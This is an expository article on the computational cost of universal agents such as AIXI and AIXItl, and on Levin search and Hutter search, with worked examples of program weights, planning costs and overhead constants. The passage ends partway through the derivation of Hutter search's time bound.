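# The computational cost of universal agents such as AIXI, and whether a Gödel machine could remove it

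## What a universal agent is and how its cost is measured

A universal agent is a mathematical definition of a decision-maker that learns to act well in any environment a computer program could simulate, starting with no knowledge of which environment it faces. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. It combines universal induction, Ray Solomonoff's 1964 method of predicting by weighing every program consistent with the data, with sequential decision theory, which chooses actions for their long-run reward. No computer can run AIXI, and its computable variant, AIXItl, is far too slow for practical use. In 2003 Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, a program that rewrites its own code once it has proved the rewrite worthwhile. In principle, such a machine might remove this kind of slowdown by rewriting itself, but whether it could depends on what the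 slowdown consists of.

### Programs and their weights

In this theory, a program is a finite string of bits, and a universal machine is an idealised computer that can imitate every other computer. *Universal Learning Theory* (2011) constructs one that reads a description of another machine, followed by that machine's input, and produces the output that machine would give. A string is a program for some data if the universal machine has read the whole string, and nothing beyond it, when it prints the last bit of the data.

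Each position in the string holds a 0 or a 1, so there are 2^l strings of l bits, which is 1,024 for 10 bits, about a million for 20 bits and about 10^30 for 100 bits. Many of these strings do nothing useful, but no general procedure can rule out all the useless ones in advance, so 2^l remains the working figure for the number of candidates.

Solomonoff's prior assigns a probability to data before any of it arrives. Imagine filling the machine's input tape by flipping a fair coin. The chance that the flips spell out one particular program of l bits is 2^(−l), since each bit has to come out right. The prior probability of the data x is the chance that the machine, running on coin flips, prints something that begins with x:

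```
M(x) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(p)), summed over all programs p whose output begins with x
```

Here ℓ(p) is the length of p in bits. Some authors mix probability distributions instead of programs, and *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) notes that the two versions agree up to a multiplicative constant.

Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, trace the idea behind Solomonoff's prior to two old maxims. Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the observations, and Ockham preferred the simplest. With Epicurus's maxim alone, a watch would be useless, because a reading of one o'clock fits both the theory that it is one o'clock and the theory that it is three and the watch is two hours slow. Solomonoff's prior keeps both theories but gives less weight to the one with the longer description.

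Suppose exactly two programs reproduce the data so far, one of 3 bits and one of 5. Their prior weights are 2^(−3) = 1/8 and 2^(−5) = 1/32. Dividing each by their sum, 5/32, gives normalised weights of 0.8 and 0.2. If the 3-bit program continues with a 1 and the 5-bit program with a 0, the predictor assigns probability 0.8 to a 1. If the next bit is a 0, the 3-bit program's weight falls to 0 and the 5-bit program's rises to 1. The normalised weights depend only on the difference in length, so programs of 103 and 105 bits would also have weights of 0.8 and 0.2.

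This way of learning needs few observations. Rathmanner and Hutter show that, for a source with no randomness, the probabilities the predictor gives to wrong next symbols add up to at most ln(1/w) over an endless run of predictions, where w is the prior weight of the true hypothesis. This bound is ln 32, or about 3.5, for a 5-bit program and about 693 for a 1,000-bit program. Each extra bit adds about 0.69, however many rival programs there are. Rathmanner and Hutter give a similar bound on the expected error for noisy sources.

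### The AIXI rule

A predictor only watches, whereas an agent also acts. AIXI lives for m cycles. In cycle k it takes an action aₖ, and the environment answers with a percept, which consists of an observation oₖ and a numerical reward rₖ. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes the rule for choosing the action in one line:

```
aₖ := arg max_{aₖ} Σ_{oₖrₖ} … max_{aₘ} Σ_{oₘrₘ} [rₖ + … + rₘ] · Σ_{q : U(q,a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ} 2^(−ℓ(q))
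```

The formula is easiest to read from the right. The letter q stands for a program that might be the environment, and 2^(−ℓ(q)) is its prior weight. The rightmost sum covers every program q that prints exactly the percepts o₁r₁ to oₘrₘ when the universal machine U runs it on the actions a₁ to aₘ. The percepts before cycle k have already happened, so programs that contradict them are excluded. The square bracket holds the total reward from the present cycle to the end of the agent's life. To its left, maximising and summing alternate, once for each remaining cycle. Each "max" picks the best action, and the Σ after it averages over the percepts that could follow. "Arg max", at the far left, returns the best action instead of its value. The agent therefore takes the action with the highest expected total reward, counting each possible environment by its weight and assuming that every later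 action will also be the best one given what it has seen by then. The weights need no normalising, because dividing them all by the same number would not change which action is best.

The order of the alternation matters. Suppose the two programs with weights 0.8 and 0.2 describe an environment with two actions, left and right, and two cycles remain. Left gives a reward of 1 under both programs. Right gives 0 under the 3-bit program and 4 under the 5-bit program. An agent that had to fix both actions in advance would choose left twice, for a total of 2. But going right once reveals which program is true. If the reward is 0, the agent goes left next and ends with 1; if it is 4, the agent goes right again and ends with 8. The expected total is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 8 = 2.4, so the rule selects right, even though right has the lower expected reward in the first cycle, 0.8 against 1. The agent explores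 without a separate bonus because the second choice is made inside the average over the first percept.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report co-authored by Hutter, states that no agent achieves a higher expected reward than AIXI when the universal prior sets the weights of the environments, although AIXI does not achieve the highest reward in every environment. This optimality depends on the prior, which depends on the choice of universal machine, because a program that is short on one machine may be longer on another. In the example above, a machine on which the second program takes 6 bits instead of 5 would cut its weight to 1/9. Going right would then be worth about 1.8, so the agent would stay with left and never learn what reward going right gives.

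The choice of universal machine matters little for prediction. One universal machine can run another's programs through an interpreter of fixed length, so program lengths change by at most a constant. *Realism about the external world* (2026) describes how researchers customarily prove only theorems that hold for every choice of machine. A bad choice can harm an agent permanently, however, because the agent gathers no evidence about actions it never takes. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) describes an extreme case, the "dogmatic prior" of Jan Leike and Hutter, which gives great weight to the hypothesis that any departure from some arbitrary policy brings zero reward forever. An AIXI with that prior may never come to act optimally. Genewein and colleagues also acknowledge that the choice of machine may matter in practice.

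AIXI is also not computable. Its innermost sum is over infinitely many programs, some of which run forever without printing the next percept, and no procedure can identify all of those. A computer could approach the right action through better and better approximations, but in general it could not tell when it had reached it. Hutter therefore calls AIXI "more a theory or formal definition rather than an algorithm".

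### Learning fast and computing fast

An agent can be efficient in two unrelated ways. It is efficient in data if it needs few observations to learn a task, and efficient in computation if it needs few steps to work out each action. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, illustrates the difference with RSA, a widely used method of encryption. The user publishes a number n, the product of two large primes p and q that stay secret. Anyone can encrypt a message using n and an auxiliary number published with it, but the standard way to decrypt one uses p and q.

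Suppose AIXI is given the public number n and an encrypted message, and is rewarded for recovering the original. The program it has to discover is short, since it only has to factor n and use the factors to decrypt the message. The program does not get longer as the key gets larger, because AIXI receives the key as an input. AIXI therefore needs very little information to master the task, so decryption is easy when difficulty is measured in observations.

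Factoring a large RSA key by trial division would take a prohibitive amount of computation. For a 2,048-bit key, each prime has about 1,024 bits, and trying possible divisors one by one could take on the order of 2^1024 attempts, a number with more than 300 digits. Cleverer methods exist, but none is known to be practical on today's computers for keys of that size. *Discrete Mathematics* (2020) states the assumption that RSA's security rests on the practical difficulty of factoring, and notes that whether breaking RSA is as hard as factoring remains an open question. The example therefore relies on long experience with the problem rather than on a theorem.

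Hutter considers this separation one of the key insights behind the theory, because it let him define ideal behaviour first and leave the question of how much computation it would take for later. The separation also means that AIXI's optimality puts no limit on computation. Even if AIXI were proved to learn from the fewest possible observations, it could still need longer than the age of the universe to choose one action.

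### Overhead and the two kinds of constant

The overhead of a general method is the computation it uses beyond what the best specialized program for the task would need. In the RSA example, someone who already knows the two primes can decrypt quickly, and any computation a universal agent uses beyond that is overhead. Overhead takes two basic forms. A multiplicative constant is a fixed factor by which a method is slower on every input. An additive constant is a fixed amount of extra time, such as a set-up phase, that does not grow with the input.

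Computer scientists usually describe running times in O-notation, which leaves out constant factors and additive constants. A running time f(n) is O(g(n)) if there is some constant c such that f(n) ≤ c·g(n) for all sufficiently large n, where n is the size of the input. The constant c can be any size, so O(1) stands for any quantity that stays below a fixed bound, even an astronomical one.

Two invented running times show what this conceals. Let a special program solve a task in n² steps. Method A needs 10^20 × n² steps and method B needs n² + 10^30. All three running times are O(n²). On a computer that performs a billion steps a second they come to:

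| | Steps | n = 1,000 | n = 10^15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Special program | n² | 0.001 seconds | 3 × 10^13 years |
| Method A | 10^20 × n² | 3 × 10^9 years | 3 × 10^33 years |
| Method B | n² + 10^30 | 3 × 10^13 years | 6 × 10^13 years |

Method A is slower than the special program by the same factor at every size. Method B's relative slowdown shrinks as n grows. At n = 10^15 it takes only twice as long as the special program, but the special program itself then takes thirty trillion years. Both methods are asymptotically optimal, meaning as fast as the best method up to constants, yet neither could solve even the small task in a human lifetime. A method that takes n³ steps is worse than both in O-notation but would finish the small task in one second.

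An additive constant has an advantage when the same set-up serves many tasks, because the agent needs to do the set-up only once. In RSA, for example, once the agent has found the factors of n, it can quickly decrypt every later message encrypted with the same key. Hutter points out that AIXItl could in theory do this, but concedes that no practical set-up time would be long enough to find the factors.

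### Proofs, consistency and soundness

AIXItl and the Gödel machine both base their actions on formal proofs. A formal system consists of a precise language for writing statements, a list of axioms, which are statements accepted without proof, and rules of inference for deriving new statements from old ones. Hutter defines a proof as a sequence of formulas in which each is either an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule. For example, if the only axiom is "0 is even" and the only rule is that if n is even, then n + 2 is even, the sequence "0 is even, 2 is even, 4 is even" is a proof that 4 is even. A computer can check such a sequence line by line without interpreting the statements. Finding a proof is harder because proofs, like programs, are strings, and the number of candidates doubles with every extra bit of length.

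A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if everything it proves is true. Soundness implies consistency, because a statement and its negation cannot both be true, but a consistent system can still prove falsehoods. For example, if we add the axiom "1 is even" to the small system above, it also proves that 3, 5 and 7 are even. These statements are false, but the system is still consistent because none of its rules can prove that a number is not even.

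The same thing happens in systems strong enough to reason about programs. For any consistent system of this kind that includes ordinary arithmetic, we can write a program that lists the system's theorems one by one and halts if it finds a contradiction. The program will run forever, but the system cannot prove this, by a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931. The axiom "the program halts" can therefore be added without contradiction, even though it is false. A machine that relied on the enlarged system could prove that a rewrite will deliver its reward as soon as the program halts, install the rewrite, and never receive the reward.

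## Why running every candidate program costs so much

AIXI's calculation covers infinitely many programs, so a computer that approximates it has to leave most of them out. Hutter's computable variants keep only the programs below a chosen length and running time. These limits let the calculation finish, but the number of programs to run doubles with each bit added to the length limit.

### Approaching AIXI without reaching it

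Hutter (2000), in *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence*, said that a formal solution of this kind always implies an algorithm that converges to the correct solution. In 2003, he described AIXI as "only asymptotically computable".

A function is limit computable if some program produces a sequence of answers that converges to the correct one. A user can stop the program at any time and take its latest answer, but cannot tell how close it is to the correct one. A program for an ordinary computable function, by contrast, stops once it has the answer.

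Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, proved that AIXI is not computable, whichever universal machine defines it. Suppose some program always chose AIXI's actions. We could then build an environment that runs a copy of that program and gives a reward of 0 until the agent's action first differs from the copy's, then 1 in every later cycle. This environment is a program, so AIXI assigns it some weight w above zero. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own behaviour, so as the zeros accumulate, the future reward it expects (on a scale from 0 to 1) falls below w. But deviating is worth at least w, because this environment would then give a reward of 1 forever. AIXI would therefore deviate, which contradicts the assumption that the program always chooses AIXI's actions.

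Leike and Hutter then asked whether AIXI is at least limit computable, and they found two obstacles. The first is that when two actions have exactly the same value, a computer that keeps refining its estimates may forever change which one it ranks higher. The second arises when the agent has no fixed lifetime. Hutter's definition for that case counts only the rewards in futures that go on forever, but some environment programs stop producing percepts, and no finite calculation can establish in general that a given program never will. The definition also leads to odd choices. If one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while another gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further reward, the agent chooses the second.

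Leike and Hutter overcome both obstacles. They deal with ties by accepting any policy (a rule that assigns an action to every history) whose value is within a small margin ε of the best. The computer can then keep its current choice until another action looks clearly better, and it stops switching after finitely many changes. For agents without a fixed lifetime, they count all rewards, including those in futures that end. With both changes, the agent is limit computable on every universal machine.

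Leike and Hutter showed that without the second change, even a nearly optimal agent is not limit computable on some universal machines. For agents with a fixed lifetime, such as the one in the rule above, the margin alone is enough. Their bounds do not settle whether the exact fixed-lifetime agent is limit computable. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) reports the same gap between the exact and the nearly optimal agent. The known methods for computing the exact agent in the limit require a computer that can also look up whether any given program halts.

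*A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) points out that nobody can use Solomonoff's method to make an inference or a decision, because its prior is not computable. Defenders reply that algorithms can approximate it, and Solomonoff himself called it a "gold standard" for judging other methods. The reply is correct, but it gives no time limit for reaching a final answer. After a year of running, the computer's current choice may be final, or it may change a million years later.

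### Limiting length and time

To get an action by a known deadline, Hutter first limited the programs in the mixture. He kept only environment programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps:

```
ξ_tl(percepts, given actions) = Σ 2^(−ℓ(ρ)) · ρ(percepts, given actions)
                                summed over all ρ with length ≤ l and time ≤ t
```

Here ρ is a program that computes the probability of a series of percepts, given the agent's actions. As l and t grow without bound, this time-bounded mixture approaches the full one. The agent needs both limits because a program's length is a poor guide to its speed. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) notes that even an environment with a short description can take extensive computation to predict.

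The cost of one action follows from counting. Let |Y| be the number of possible actions, |X| the number of possible percepts and h the number of cycles the agent looks ahead. Each cycle can go |Y| · |X| ways, so there are |Y|^h · |X|^h possible futures. For each future, the agent has to work out its probability under every program in the mixture. There are about 2^l programs, and each runs for up to t steps. Multiplying these numbers gives the computation per cycle:

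```
|Y|^h · |X|^h · 2^l · t
```

This is an order of magnitude. There are just under 2^(l+1) strings of at most l bits, but O-notation omits the constant factor of 2.

The formula contains two exponentials with different causes. The factor |Y|^h · |X|^h is the cost of planning, and the agent would pay it even if it knew exactly which environment it was in. The factor 2^l is the cost of not knowing, and the agent would pay it even if it looked only one cycle ahead. Take an agent with 4 actions and 16 percepts, so that each cycle can go 64, or 2^6, ways:

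| | One cycle ahead | Ten cycles ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Known environment | 2^6 · t | 2^60 · t |
| Unknown environment, programs up to 100 bits | 2^106 · t | 2^160 · t |

With four actions and sixteen percepts, planning ten cycles ahead involves 2^60 branches, or about 10^18. A computer that performs 10^18 steps a second needs about a second to visit each branch once. For fifteen cycles, it needs about 39 years. A world with so few percepts is also tiny, since a black-and-white image of ten by ten pixels can take 2^100 forms.

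Hutter did not settle how far ahead a universal agent should look. In his 2000 paper, he considered letting the horizon grow with the agent's age, since people aged k years usually do not plan beyond about the next k years. In the small world above, the planning factor would then be 64^k in cycle k. He also mentioned a fixed horizon of 2^(2^16) cycles, a number with nearly 20,000 digits. Either horizon is easy to write into a definition, but the planning tree grows exponentially with the horizon.

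The time-bounded mixture is universal only in a weak sense. It does at least as well as any agent that knows a particular environment within the limits and searches the full tree of futures, but it takes 2^l times as long. Hutter calls these competitors "completely uninteresting from a practical point of view". His example is chess, where the result guarantees an agent superior to any brute-force player with t steps per move. A brute-force player examines every continuation to a fixed depth and plays very badly with a reasonable t, so the guarantee would be useless for chess even if the factor 2^l did not matter.

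Another weakness is that these competitors start from scratch in every cycle. A practical chess program keeps what it worked out on earlier moves, and Hutter doubts that any interesting AI system works without reusing earlier work. The mixture also requires an environment that a program can compute within t steps. Hutter considers this reasonable for many problems of prediction, classification and function minimisation. The requirement is harder to meet when the environment contains a skilled opponent or the chemistry of large biological molecules.

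### How AIXItl chooses an action

AIXItl avoids the planning tree by running programs that might be the agent, rather than programs that might be the environment. Each candidate is at most l bits long, runs for at most t steps per cycle, keeps its notes from earlier cycles, and may plan by any method that fits within these limits. A chess-playing candidate could ignore most continuations and judge positions by rules of thumb.

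AIXItl then has to choose one candidate's action. Ideally, it would compare each candidate's expected future reward under the universal prior, but computing that is as hard as computing AIXI. Hutter therefore makes every candidate output both an action and a rating of its own expected future reward in each cycle. AIXItl takes the action with the highest rating.

This only works if the ratings are trustworthy, because a useless program could print a rating of a billion. Hutter's condition for admitting a program p is the "valid approximation", VA(p):

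```
VA(p):  in every cycle and after every possible history,
        rating printed by p  ≤  expected future reward of following p
```

A program that satisfies the condition may underrate but never overrate itself. AIXItl cannot check the condition by calculation because the right-hand side is not computable, so it admits p only if it finds a formal proof of VA(p).

We can prove a lower bound on the optimal value, even though nobody can compute that value exactly, because a computer can approach it from below. The computer runs more and more environment programs for longer and longer, and each program that reproduces the history adds a non-negative amount to the total. A candidate can stop this process after a fixed number of steps and print the total so far as its rating. The total never exceeds the true value, and we can prove this from the candidate's code. By allowing more steps, we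 get provably valid candidates whose ratings are as close to the optimum as we like. A program that always prints 0 as its rating is also valid, as long as rewards are never negative.

The complete procedure has a set-up phase, steps 1 to 3, which AIXItl carries out once, and a loop, steps 4 to 6, which it repeats in every cycle:

1. Write down every string of l_P bits, where l_P is a chosen limit on the length of proofs. Check each string, and keep the program p whenever the string is a correct proof of VA(p).
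2. Discard every program longer than l bits.
3. Attach a timer to each remaining program. If the program has not answered within t steps, stop it for that cycle and record a rating of 0 with an arbitrary action.
4. Run all the remaining programs on the history so far.
5. Take the action of the program with the highest rating.
6. Receive the next percept, add it to the history and return to step 4.

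Suppose there are three candidate programs. In some cycle, program A suggests left with a rating of 3, and program B suggests right with a rating of 5. Program C would suggest waiting, with a rating of 100, but AIXItl removed it during the set-up because no proof of VA(C) exists. AIXItl therefore goes right. If A has the higher rating in the next cycle, AIXItl follows A. Each program receives the actions AIXItl actually took, along with the percepts, because AIXItl may not have followed that program's suggestions.

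### The theorem and its limits

Hutter's theorem states that AIXItl is "effectively more or equally intelligent" than any program p that has at most l bits, uses at most t steps per cycle and has a proof of VA(p) of at most l_P bits. This means that AIXItl's rating is at least as high as p's in every cycle and after every history. The theorem follows almost directly from the construction, since AIXItl runs all of these programs and adopts the highest rating.

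The theorem also states the costs:

| | Computation |
|---|---|
| Set-up, once | O(l_P² · 2^(l_P)) |
| Each cycle | O(2^l · t) |

The set-up checks 2^(l_P) strings, and each check takes up to about l_P² steps. In each cycle, up to about 2^l programs run for t steps each. The factor 2^l is a multiplicative constant, and the set-up time is an additive constant. AIXItl itself is a short program because it only has to store a fixed procedure and the three limits, and its length grows with the logarithm of the product of the limits.

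Hutter calls the factor 2^l "unreasonably large" and accepts it as a known drawback of methods that run every candidate. He also notes that, for any reasonable number of cycles, the set-up takes much longer than all the cycles together. This is because a proof of VA(p) must contain p, so l_P is at least the length of p and typically far greater.

The theorem also ranks programs by their ratings, which may differ from their rewards. If program D would earn 6 but can only justify a rating of 2, while program B would earn 5.5 and can justify 5, AIXItl follows B. Hutter doubts that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could find good actions without some process of justification, but he concedes that it might be unable to turn that justification into a good estimate of expected reward within a reasonable time. AIXItl also rejects any program that is valid but has no proof of validity,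 or only proofs longer than l_P.

Switching between programs can also be difficult, because one program may steer the environment into a situation that only it can handle, leaving a program with a better general strategy unable to take over. Hutter compares this to chess, where it is hard to take over another player's game halfway through but easy to replace the player before the next game. He expects little trouble in environments made up of separate episodes.

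### How large the numbers are

If l = 100 bits and t = 10^6 steps, one cycle takes about 2^100 × 10^6 steps, or 1.27 × 10^36. A machine that performs 10^18 steps a second would need about 1.27 × 10^18 seconds, or 40 billion years, which is nearly three times the age of the universe, to choose a single action.

One hundred bits is about a dozen characters of ordinary text. The set-up has to search proofs longer than that. With l_P = 1,000 bits, or 125 characters, the set-up takes about 10^307 steps, or more than 10^281 years on the same machine. The agent would have to run for about 10^271 cycles before its cycles had taken as many steps as its set-up.

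Faster hardware hardly changes this, because doubling the machine's speed only allows programs one bit longer to be run in the same time. An AI training run of 5 × 10^26 operations, roughly the scale estimated for the largest runs, could run every program of about 88 bits for one step. A thousand times as many operations would extend this to about 98 bits. The slowdown factor reaches 10^1000 for programs of only about 3,322 bits, or 415 bytes. That is the size of a short paragraph, and most useful software is far longer.

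Each extra bit of program length doubles the computation but adds only about 0.69 to the bound on a universal predictor's total error. A predictor could therefore learn a 1,000-bit environment from a manageable number of observations, but running every candidate program would take far too much computation.

Hutter concludes that a direct implementation of AIXItl is possible at best for toy environments. Instead of listing every string, he suggests using cleverer ways to choose candidates and prove their validity, such as genetic algorithms or advanced theorem provers. But he expects that eliminating 2^l without giving up universality "will almost certainly be a very difficult task". His theoretical solution, Hutter search, removes the multiplicative constant but introduces an even larger additive one.

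### What the computation buys

Although AIXItl needs a great deal of computation, it needs no advance knowledge of the task. Hutter argues that if some program within the limits outperforms human intelligence, AIXItl will too, slower by a constant factor. The program would also need provable ratings high enough for AIXItl to select it. He considers the method inferior to human thinking only in the computation it needs, because it must prove every estimate rigorously and search for the proofs blindly. He concedes that the construction seems to have moved the problem of AI to a different level, but regards reducing the problem to computational questions as progress in itself.

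The best action still depends on the choice of universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015) give one extreme example in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, for an agent with two actions and a lifetime of m cycles. On their machine, every program begins with m extra bits, one for each cycle. A 1 swaps the two actions before they reach the rest of the program, and a 0 leaves them as they are. All patterns of swaps have equal weight, so the agent expects the same percepts whatever it does. Every way of acting is then optimal, and AIXI's behaviour depends entirely on how it breaks ties. Leike and Hutter call this machine unnatural because its shortest program has more bits than the agent's lifetime has cycles.

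Their dogmatic prior, which makes AIXI follow an arbitrary policy, does not depend on the lifetime in this way. They take any computable policy and build an environment that behaves like the ordinary universal mixture while the agent follows the policy, but gives reward 0 forever after the first deviation. They give this environment a weight of 1/2 and the ordinary mixture a weight of ε/2. While the agent follows the policy, both make the same predictions, so no observation can shift weight from one to the other. The expected value of deviating is at most ε/(1 + ε). With ε = 0.1, that is about 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the agent keeps following the policy as long as it expects a value above 0.1 from doing so, even if another policy would achieve close to 1.

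These priors undermine the usual arguments that AIXI is optimal. One argument uses Legg-Hutter intelligence, a score that averages an agent's expected reward over all computable environments, weighted by a universal prior. AIXI gets the highest score if the agent and the score use the same universal Turing machine. Leike and Hutter proved that if the machines differ, AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and an agent that does nothing can score arbitrarily close to the maximum.

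Another argument relied on Pareto optimality, which AIXI has on every machine. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal, because for each one there are environments that reward it and punish the alternatives. They conclude that AIXI is a relative theory, though it may still serve as a gold standard. Adding an exploration component can reduce the problem of bad priors.

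Like AIXI, AIXItl depends on the choice of machine, because its ratings are bounds on the reward expected under the same prior. A complete search through 2^100 candidates finds the action with the highest proven rating for one choice of machine. If that choice is bad, more computation only brings the agent closer to optimal behavior under a bad prior.

Leike and Hutter also proved that computable policies can score arbitrarily close to AIXI when later rewards count for less and less. Such a policy needs only a table of AIXI's actions for the first k cycles, and can do anything afterwards. With 16 possible percepts and ten cycles, the table has about 73 billion entries, which an ordinary data centre could store and consult almost instantly. But filling in the table requires AIXI's own calculation. A nearly optimal agent can therefore take little computation to run even when finding it takes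 a prohibitive amount.

### Removing the limits on length and time

The limits l and t are somewhat arbitrary, since nobody knows in advance how long or slow the right program is. In *Computable Variants of AIXI which are More Powerful than AIXItl*, Katayama (2019) constructed a family of computable agents without these limits, called UCAI (Unlimited Computable AI). Like AIXI, these agents weigh environment programs.

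Katayama had to solve three problems. Some programs run forever, there are infinitely many programs to add up, and a computer cannot always compare two real numbers, because it would never finish comparing two equal ones digit by digit. He avoids programs that run forever by using languages in which every program finishes. These languages cannot express every computation, but they can imitate a Turing machine (the standard model of a computer) with any fixed time limit.

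For the infinite sum, Katayama uses lazy evaluation, which postpones each calculation until its result is needed. The agent calculates the value of each action digit by digit, starting with the most significant. Longer programs have smaller weights, so eventually the programs not yet run could not, even together, change which action is best, and the agent stops. To prevent exact ties, Katayama subtracts a tiny random amount from each program's weight, for example less than one part in 2^64. Two actions then have exactly the same value with probability 0, unless the agent can tell beforehand that they are equal. The agent therefore finds the best action in finite time with probability 1.

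The agents can represent a wider range of environments than AIXItl can. Katayama also expects them to make better use of the time before a deadline, because they can skip long programs when the short ones already determine the best action. If time runs out, the agent chooses among the actions that look best based on the digits it has computed so far.

UCAI's computation time is finite but can still be very long. UCAI has to simulate the environment many times in each cycle, and its formula alternates between actions and percepts as AIXI's does, so it brings back the planning tree that AIXItl avoided. Katayama describes the time saved by lazy evaluation as unpredictable, because it depends on the history. When two actions are close in value, the agent has to consult longer programs to tell which is better, and each extra bit of length doubles the number of candidates.

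## Universal search and the constants it hides

AIXItl allows every candidate program the same number of steps. Levin search, which Leonid Levin published in 1973, gives shorter programs more time and stops when one produces an answer that passes a check. Hutter search, from 2002, spends most of its time running a single program and the rest looking for proofs that another program would be faster. Both methods are asymptotically optimal, but neither removes the exponential factor, which multiplies the running time in Levin search and mostly moves into an additive constant in Hutter search.

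### Levin search

Levin search works on inversion problems. Given a function g that a computer can evaluate quickly and a target x, the task is to find some y for which g(y) = x. In factoring, for example, g multiplies two numbers, x is the public key and y is the pair of secret primes.

The search runs all programs in parallel and gives each program p, of length l(p) bits, a fraction 2^(−l(p)) of the total time. A 3-bit program gets 1/8 of the time and a 10-bit program gets 1/1,024. The programs must form a prefix-free code, in which no program is the beginning of another, so that these fractions add up to at most 1. Whenever a program prints a candidate y, the search computes g(y) and stops if it equals x.

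Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the bound on the total time:

```
time of Levin search ≤ 2^(l(p)) · time_p⁺(x)
```

Here time_p⁺(x) is the time p takes to find a solution plus the time to check it. Because p receives a 2^(-l(p)) share of the steps, it has enough to finish once the total reaches 2^(l(p)) times the number it needs. This holds for every program that solves the problem, so the smallest such product bounds the search time. If a 10-bit program needs a million steps and a 30-bit program needs a hundred, the products are about 10^9 and 10^11, and the search finishes with the 10-bit program even though it is slower.

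In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem*, Levin (2022) defines Kt as the length of a program plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. The two programs in the example above have a Kt of about 30 and 37. The search generates and checks every candidate with a Kt of up to k in about 2^k steps. In *Randomness Conservation Inequalities; Information and Independence in Mathematical Theories*, first published in 1984, Levin (2026) states that searching in order of increasing Kt is the fastest way to solve any search problem, within a constant factor.

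In the RSA example, a program that contains one of the 1,024-bit primes is fast but more than 1,024 bits long, while a trial-division program is short but may take on the order of 2^1024 steps. Levin search needs roughly 2^1024 steps or more to succeed with either program, so it would be feasible only if some factoring program were both short and fast.

An ordinary computer has to run the programs one after another. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (Chedid, 2017) describes a version that starts with a budget of 2 steps and doubles it at each restart. With a budget of t steps, it runs every program p whose length l(p) is at most log₂ t bits for t · 2^(−l(p)) steps. All the earlier budgets together are smaller than the last one, so the restarts at most double the time. The last budget may also be up to twice as large as necessary, which can double the time again.

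Another schedule looks much worse. It comes from Ming Li and Paul Vitányi, who numbered the programs and ran program 1 on every second step, program 2 on every second remaining step, and so on:

```
1 2 1 3 1 2 1 4 1 2 1 3 1 2 1 5 …
```

Program k runs on every 2^k-th step, so if it needs t steps, the search takes at most 2^k · t + 2^(k−1) steps. Here k is the program's position in the list, not its length. If the list is ordered by length, a 20-bit program is at about position one million, and the slowdown factor is about 2^1,000,000, compared with 2^20 for Levin search.

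Hutter pointed out that this schedule is still asymptotically as good as Levin search. Levin search is itself a program in the list, so the schedule runs it at regular intervals and is at most a fixed factor slower. That factor is 2 to the power of Levin search's position in the list, which is why Hutter recommends using Levin search directly.

The factor 2^(l(p)) does not grow with the input. If any program can factor n-digit numbers in time proportional to n³, then Levin search can too, without anyone having to find that program first, provided that checking an answer is no slower. For a 1,000-bit program, however, the factor is about 10^301. Levin recalls that Andrey Kolmogorov, whose work on complexity had inspired the method, was unimpressed by its optimality and found it too abstract.

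### Why the answers need a quick check

Many short programs print something quickly, and nearly all of it is wrong, so the search needs a check to determine which output to accept. The check has to be quick because its running time counts toward the bound, and the search may have to repeat it for a huge number of wrong answers.

Some problems do not fit this form. Hutter's examples include matrix multiplication, reinforcement learning and deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Values for the variables that make the formula true confirm a "yes", but nobody knows a quick way to confirm every "no". In reinforcement learning, trying an action does not show that it had the highest expected reward, so AIXItl relies on proofs.

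### Hutter search

Hutter search replaces the check with a proof. It starts from a program p\* that computes the right answer but may be slow, or from a formal specification of the answer. It then looks for proofs that some program p always gives the same answer as p\* and never takes more than t_p(x) steps on an input x. The time bound t_p is a short program, such as one that computes 2n³ from the input size n.

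Three processes run in parallel:

- **Process A** gets 10% of the time. It goes through all possible proofs in order of length. Whenever a correct proof ends with a statement of the right form, it adds the pair (p, t_p) to a list.
- **Process B** gets 10%. It computes the time bounds on the list for the actual input x, giving each pair a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)), and records which program has the lowest bound so far.
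- **Process C** gets 80%. It runs the program with the lowest bound for 1 step, then starts again with a limit of 2 steps, then 4, 8 and so on, switching to a better program at a restart if B has found one. When a program finishes, C prints its answer and stops all three processes.

Process B is necessary because the best program can depend on the input. For example, a bound of 10n³ is lower than one of 1,000n² when n is below 100, but higher when n is above 100.

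Hutter's theorem states that for every program p with such a proof:

```
time of Hutter search ≤ 5 · t_p(x) + d_p · time_tp(x) + c_p
```

Here time_tp(x) is the time it takes to compute the bound t_p(x), and d_p and c_p are constants that depend on p but not on x.

To derive this, let L be the length in bits of the shortest proof about p. There are fewer than 2^(L+1) strings of at most L bits, and checking one takes O(L²) steps. Process A has a tenth of the time, so it adds p to the list by the time

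```
T_A ≤ 10 · 2^(L+1) · O(L²)
```

Process B then has to compute t_p(x). It also has a tenth of the time, and it gives this pair a share of 2^(−l(p)−l(t_p)), so it finishes by

```
T_B ≤ T_A + 10 · 2^(l(p)+l(t_p)) · time_tp(x)
```

Process C now has p, or a program with an even lower time bound. If t_p(x) is large compared with the work C has already done, C's step limit must grow before the program can finish. The limits are powers of 2, so the first sufficient limit can be up to twice t_p(x). The earlier runs together take about as long again, so C needs at most 4 · t_p(x) steps. C gets 80% of the time, so this takes 4/0.8 = 5 times t_p(x).

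If t_p(x) is small, C may be in the middle of a long run of another program, with a limit of k steps, when B finds p. C has 80% of the time, so k is at most 0.8 · T_B. C finishes that run and then runs p for up to 2k steps, which is enough for it to finish. All of C's runs, including this one, add up to at most 4k steps, so the total time is at most 4 · T_B.

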